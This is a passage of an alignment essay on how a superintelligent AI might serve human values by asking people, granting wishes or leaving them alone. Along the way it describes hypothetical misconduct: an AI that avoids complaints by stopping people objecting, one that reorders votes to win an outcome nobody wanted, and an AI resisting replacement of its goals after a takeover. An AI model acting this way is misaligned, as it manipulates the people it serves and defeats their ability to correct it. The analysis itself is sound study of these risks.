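The AI also has to want to know the answers. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023) describes caring about someone as predicting what she would want and liking the thought of her getting it. Its example is a friend who collects dolls. Someone who cares about her this way is pleased when she finds a new doll, even if dolls don't interest him. If she lost interest in them, he would want to know so that he could stop buying them.

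An AI that merely disliked objections would behave very differently, because it could avoid them by preventing people from objecting. In Yudkowsky's story of the burning building, a wishing machine has a Regret Button and avoids any future in which its owner presses the button. When the building explodes, the owner reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls on him before he can press it. An AI that had learned to avoid complaints could do the same more gently, by making people too cheerful or too busy to complain.

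### How approved steps can lead somewhere nobody wanted

Soares objected to Christiano that people might approve of every step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. This can happen in two ways, which require different remedies.

People's wants can be inconsistent even when they don't change. Suppose Leila, Sam and their mother decide by majority vote how to run their town. They can keep the present rules, adopt reform A, adopt reform B, or keep the present rules but hold fewer elections.

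| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | Present rules | Fewer elections | Reform B | Reform A |
| Sam | Reform A | Present rules | Fewer elections | Reform B |
| Their mother | Reform B | Reform A | Present rules | Fewer elections |

The AI first proposes replacing the present rules with reform A, and Sam and his mother agree. It then proposes reform B, which Leila and their mother prefer to A. Finally it proposes fewer elections, which Leila and Sam prefer to B. A majority has approved each change, but all three people prefer the rules they started with to fewer elections. An AI that wanted fewer elections could get them just by choosing the order of its questions.

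If the AI also asked whether they would like to go back to the original arrangement, all three would say yes, which would reveal the problem. So an AI that consulted people honestly would compare each new arrangement with the original as well as with the previous one.

This remedy fails if the steps change what people want. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes, with every pill making him 1 per cent less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him a murderer at once. But he might take five of these and give the money to charity, since a man with 95 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance is still very peaceful. After five pills he cares slightly less about peace, so he is content to drop to 90 per cent. After 20 of these decisions he has no reluctance left, and the original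 Gandhi made only the first of them. Asking the final Gandhi whether he wants to go back would not help, because he would say no.

Alexander's remedy is to commit to a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to stop at five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. A superintelligent AI could enforce such commitments very reliably, if it was willing to put people's earlier wishes above their present ones.

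But a fence also blocks improvements. A slave-owner in the 1820s might have fenced off every step towards thinking slavery wrong. To tell his case from Gandhi's, the AI would have to work out which changes each man, before changing, would have welcomed if he had known more. Asking was supposed to make this difficult judgement about informed preferences unnecessary.

Existing chatbots provide some evidence of how well approval works as a check. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such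 harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages word for word, sent them, and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their approval at the time was a poor guide to what they thought afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

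The study has limits as evidence about consultation. It mostly measured the potential for harm, since the researchers could seldom see what users did next. Users who rate conversations may also not be typical, and Sharma and colleagues note that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer. The regrets are more encouraging, because they show that asking people again later can catch errors that asking at the time missed. But those users still had their original values, which the final Gandhi has lost.

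### Granting wishes

The simplest way to let people decide is to give them whatever they ask for. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the website of If Anyone Builds It that if an AI granted every wish without safeguards, humanity would end the first time somebody wished for it. If each of the world's eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of making that wish on a given day, there would be about eight such wishes a day, and humanity would have roughly one chance in 3,000 of surviving the first day.

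The AI could keep people apart and limit the energy each wish used, so that nobody could harm anyone else, but people could still harm themselves. If each person had a 1 per cent chance each year of making a wish that permanently damaged their mind, about 63 per cent would do so within a century.

Soares calls this giving people power before wisdom. Yudkowsky favoured something close to it when he was younger. He recalls in *Devil's Offers* (2008) that he thought a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options and do as they asked. He later concluded he had held this view partly because it was easy to get others to accept. He changed his mind while reading *The Golden Age*, a novel by John C. Wright in which machines will make almost any alteration to a person's mind on request. People in the novel have to be strong all their lives, because one weak moment is enough to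 ruin them.

Yudkowsky suggests that people should be free to do dangerous things by their own efforts, but that nobody should hand them the means. Someone who wanted to rewire her own brain would have to learn neuroscience first, and he hopes that by the time she could do it, she would know better. One reader replied that being able to recreate a power is not a particularly strong sign that someone will use it well. Another observed that learning how to make a change is easier than learning how to fix it if it goes wrong.

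A third reader proposed copying Windows XP, which restored the old screen settings after a few seconds in case the new ones left the user unable to see anything. An AI could treat changes of mind the same way. If Sam asked to be less stubborn, the AI could make the change, undo it after a month, and ask the old Sam whether he wanted it again. He would remember the month and judge it by his original values. He might have done something that month that he could not undo, such as getting married, but this would still be a much better test than asking the new Sam.

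None of this helps with Soares's baby, who has no opinion about growing up. An AI might instead try to predict what the baby would say as an adult. Parents do something similar when they have a screaming child vaccinated, and *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* acknowledges that we override children's wishes on the assumption that their future selves will be grateful. But the kind of adult the baby became would depend on how the AI chose to raise it. A girl raised to be obedient may grow up to be glad of it, though she might have been just as glad to be raised to be independent. If she would approve of either upbringing, the AI cannot use her approval to choose between them.

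### Leaving people alone

If helping people is so difficult, a cautious AI could do less of it. When Soares argued in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that humans would struggle to grant an alien species' wishes without harming it, a commenter asked whether humans couldn't, at worst, leave the aliens alone. The commenter suggested that someone worried about ruining the aliens' lives could decline to give them any power or wisdom. By the same reasoning, an AI that knew its idea of what is good for humans was unreliable could give them a planet or a star and stay away.

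Not meddling is a large part of what Carlsmith means by niceness in the essay *Being nicer than Clippy*. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. Carlsmith observes that a utilitarian who wanted to fill the universe with the most efficient form of pleasure would also have a reason to use everybody's atoms, so wanting to make something better than paperclips would not by itself keep anyone alive. A nice agent gives some weight to what others want simply because they want it, so their wish not to die is in itself a reason not to kill them.

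Carlsmith asks readers to imagine a group of people who obey the law, treat their neighbours well, and spend all their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in neat boxes in their backyards. Most of us would find this odd but wouldn't feel entitled to stop them. He uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs. Liberal societies let people with very different values live together partly by ignoring most such wishes.

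An AI with this attitude could be wrong about what is good for people and still do little damage. It might think Leila's school was a waste of time, just as she might think her neighbour's paperclips were, and still let her open it. Many of the worst outcomes for survivors involve preferences that lead an AI to interfere in people's lives, such as a preference for agreeable people or for people with the values of the 2020s.

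### What abstention leaves open

An AI that meant to leave people alone would first have to decide whom to include. Yudkowsky and Soares's paradise for nematodes shows how wide a range of creatures an AI might include, and some humans would include even more. One person in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free* claimed to feel a moral obligation to respect the "artistic intent" of bacterial genomes, and wanted all bacteria to become vegan.

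The answer would affect how much freedom humans had. Carlsmith thinks it can be right to cross one person's boundary to stop them from violating someone else's, since nobody may torture a child in their own living room. He expects the same to be true of mistreating conscious computer programs at home. An AI that agreed, and counted chickens as persons, would leave people alone except when they farmed chickens. Many people would consider this an improvement, but the farmers would not feel left alone.

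The AI would next have to decide how much to give people. Carlsmith admits that anyone following an ethic of boundaries has to settle when something becomes someone's, whether wild animals own their territory, and when taxation is fair. He also says that distant galaxies are not ours in any meaningful sense, so an AI could take nearly all of them without crossing a boundary. Even a generous gift might not last. If people received enough for a hundred times the present population, and their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, they would reach the limit in about 460 years. The AI would then have to give them more, limit births, or let them compete for what they had.

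An AI that left people alone would also have to decide whether to let them destroy themselves. If a society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of wiping itself out, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a different danger, in which an AI turns everyone into uploads, puts them in a simulated world and leaves them alone. The first few who learn to control that world then rule the others until the stars die out. The AI would have kept its promise not to interfere, but nearly everyone would be worse off than if it had interfered a little.

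A caretaker AI would probably never let people build another superintelligent AI, because the new one could threaten it. People with a star of their own might eventually try. The caretaker would therefore probably watch them closely enough to prevent this, even if it ignored everything else they did.

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* describes a possible compromise. He noticed that law is useful partly because it is predictable, which lets people plan their lives around it. Gravity is also predictable. Nobody expects an exception to it, and engineers who understand it can build aeroplanes. He suggests that a powerful AI could give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and otherwise not interfere. For example, one rule might make it impossible to kill anyone who did not want to die. He had not thought of a less harmful way to help people.

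He also shows that the size of a gift is a poor measure of interference. Suppose an AI wants Leila to have at least a million dollars, predicts that she will earn $999,750, and gives her $250. If she had earned nothing, the AI would have given her the whole million, so her work made no difference to whether she reached it. Another AI gives her a million at the start and lets her earn the $999,750 on top. It has given her 4,000 times as much, but each dollar she earns now makes her a dollar richer. A caretaker that quietly made up every shortfall in people's lives could leave them feeling in charge of their lives while having very little actual control over them.

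Someone would still have to choose the rules. An AI that got them slightly wrong would repeat the error everywhere and forever, unless it let people propose changes. The safest arrangement might therefore be an AI that rarely interfered and asked people about the few things it did.

### Pointing at what people are trying to do

An AI could serve people's values without having a list of them, either by asking people what they want or by leaving them alone. It could also do so with a goal that refers to whatever people are trying to do, or to their coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a goal possible in principle. It resembles the wish "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", which Yudkowsky in 2007 thought safe only with a genie that shared all our standards.

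An advantage of such a goal over a list is that it would refer to people's new values if their values changed. An AI that held it would therefore have no reason to preserve the values of the 2020s.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless call the proposal "alchemy" at present, for several reasons. It removes only the difficulty of giving the AI many separate values in the right proportions. Developers would still have to give the AI the right idea of humanity and of trying, and make it pursue that idea in the right way. A person can try to do conflicting things. Sam, for instance, is trying to give up smoking and also trying to find somewhere that sells cigarettes at midnight. Developers would also have to use indirect training methods, and hurry because of their competitors. Even if developers succeeded, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the goal would survive once the AI began to reflect and modify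 itself.

In practice, they consider it more important for an AI to let humans change it when they find a mistake, even if the change would greatly alter what it does. They think this is hard to maintain as AIs become more capable, because an AI pursuing a goal has reason to resist anyone who would replace that goal. After a takeover, people could no longer correct the AI itself, though they might still be able to correct its plans for a town or a school.

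### Is it easier to learn to ask than to know the answer?

*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* makes the best case that a wish to satisfy others is easy to acquire. Two people carrying a table across a room usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each predicts what the other would prefer. Any mind that can follow instructions well must be able to make predictions like this. To care about people, it only needs to also value the outcomes it predicts they will like. Infants try to work out what others want, and animals learn faster once they realise someone is training them and start guessing what the trainer intends.

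*Niceness is unnatural* gives a reason to think the extra step is harder than it looks. People probably predict one another with the same parts of the brain they use to understand themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can easily become painful. An AI with a different design might predict pain accurately and feel nothing about it. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* replies that language models already predict people fairly well despite their different design, but this supports only the claim about prediction. One commenter on it accepted that the motive might have a short description, but doubted that an AI would have a place where anyone could insert it.

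The behavior that training rewards probably matters more than the length of the description. A chatbot gets plenty of practice at finding out what users want, since it does better when it understands them. It gets much less practice at leaving people alone, because users who ask for help seldom give high ratings to an assistant that does nothing. Training an agent not to touch files outside its task comes closer, but leaving a file alone is different from letting a person live their own life. An AI might therefore learn to ask people what they want more readily than it learns to leave them alone. Carlsmith does not claim that the ethics of boundaries is natural enough for many kinds of minds to arrive at it.

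Asking also requires an AI to get fewer things right. If it had to understand only whom to ask, what counts as a real answer, and how to avoid influencing that answer, and had a 90 per cent chance of getting each right, it would get all three right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the 20 features of a good life. This comparison overstates the advantage of asking, because these three things are probably harder to learn than most of the 20. Ratings from satisfied users, for example, reveal very little about how to avoid influencing the answer.

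An AI that cared about people only weakly, but enough to save them, would also care enough to take the trouble of running their lives, if its idea of human good favoured doing so. A weight of about 15 trillionths on its care for people is enough for an AI to build shelters. If it thought that managing people would satisfy that care by an extra tenth, it would be willing to use up to 1.5 trillionths of its resources to do so. For an AI that could reach 10<sup>20</sup> stars, that is 150 million stars.

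Weak respect for boundaries would not protect people from the AI's other preferences either. If the AI counted their independence as one small good among many, a slight preference for agreeable people could outweigh it. A mother who treats her daughter's diary as off limits does not keep weighing her curiosity against the girl's privacy. An AI could treat people's lives as off limits too, but then its respect for their boundaries would not be weak. Such strong respect would also be surprising in an AI that had just taken over, because Carlsmith counts overthrowing the government among the clearest boundary violations.

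If an AI that cared only weakly about humans left them alone, the most likely reason would be neglect. Greenblatt observed that people and organisations rarely get round to their smallest priorities. An AI that seldom thought about humans would seldom interfere with them, but it might also seldom check whether their shelters still had air.
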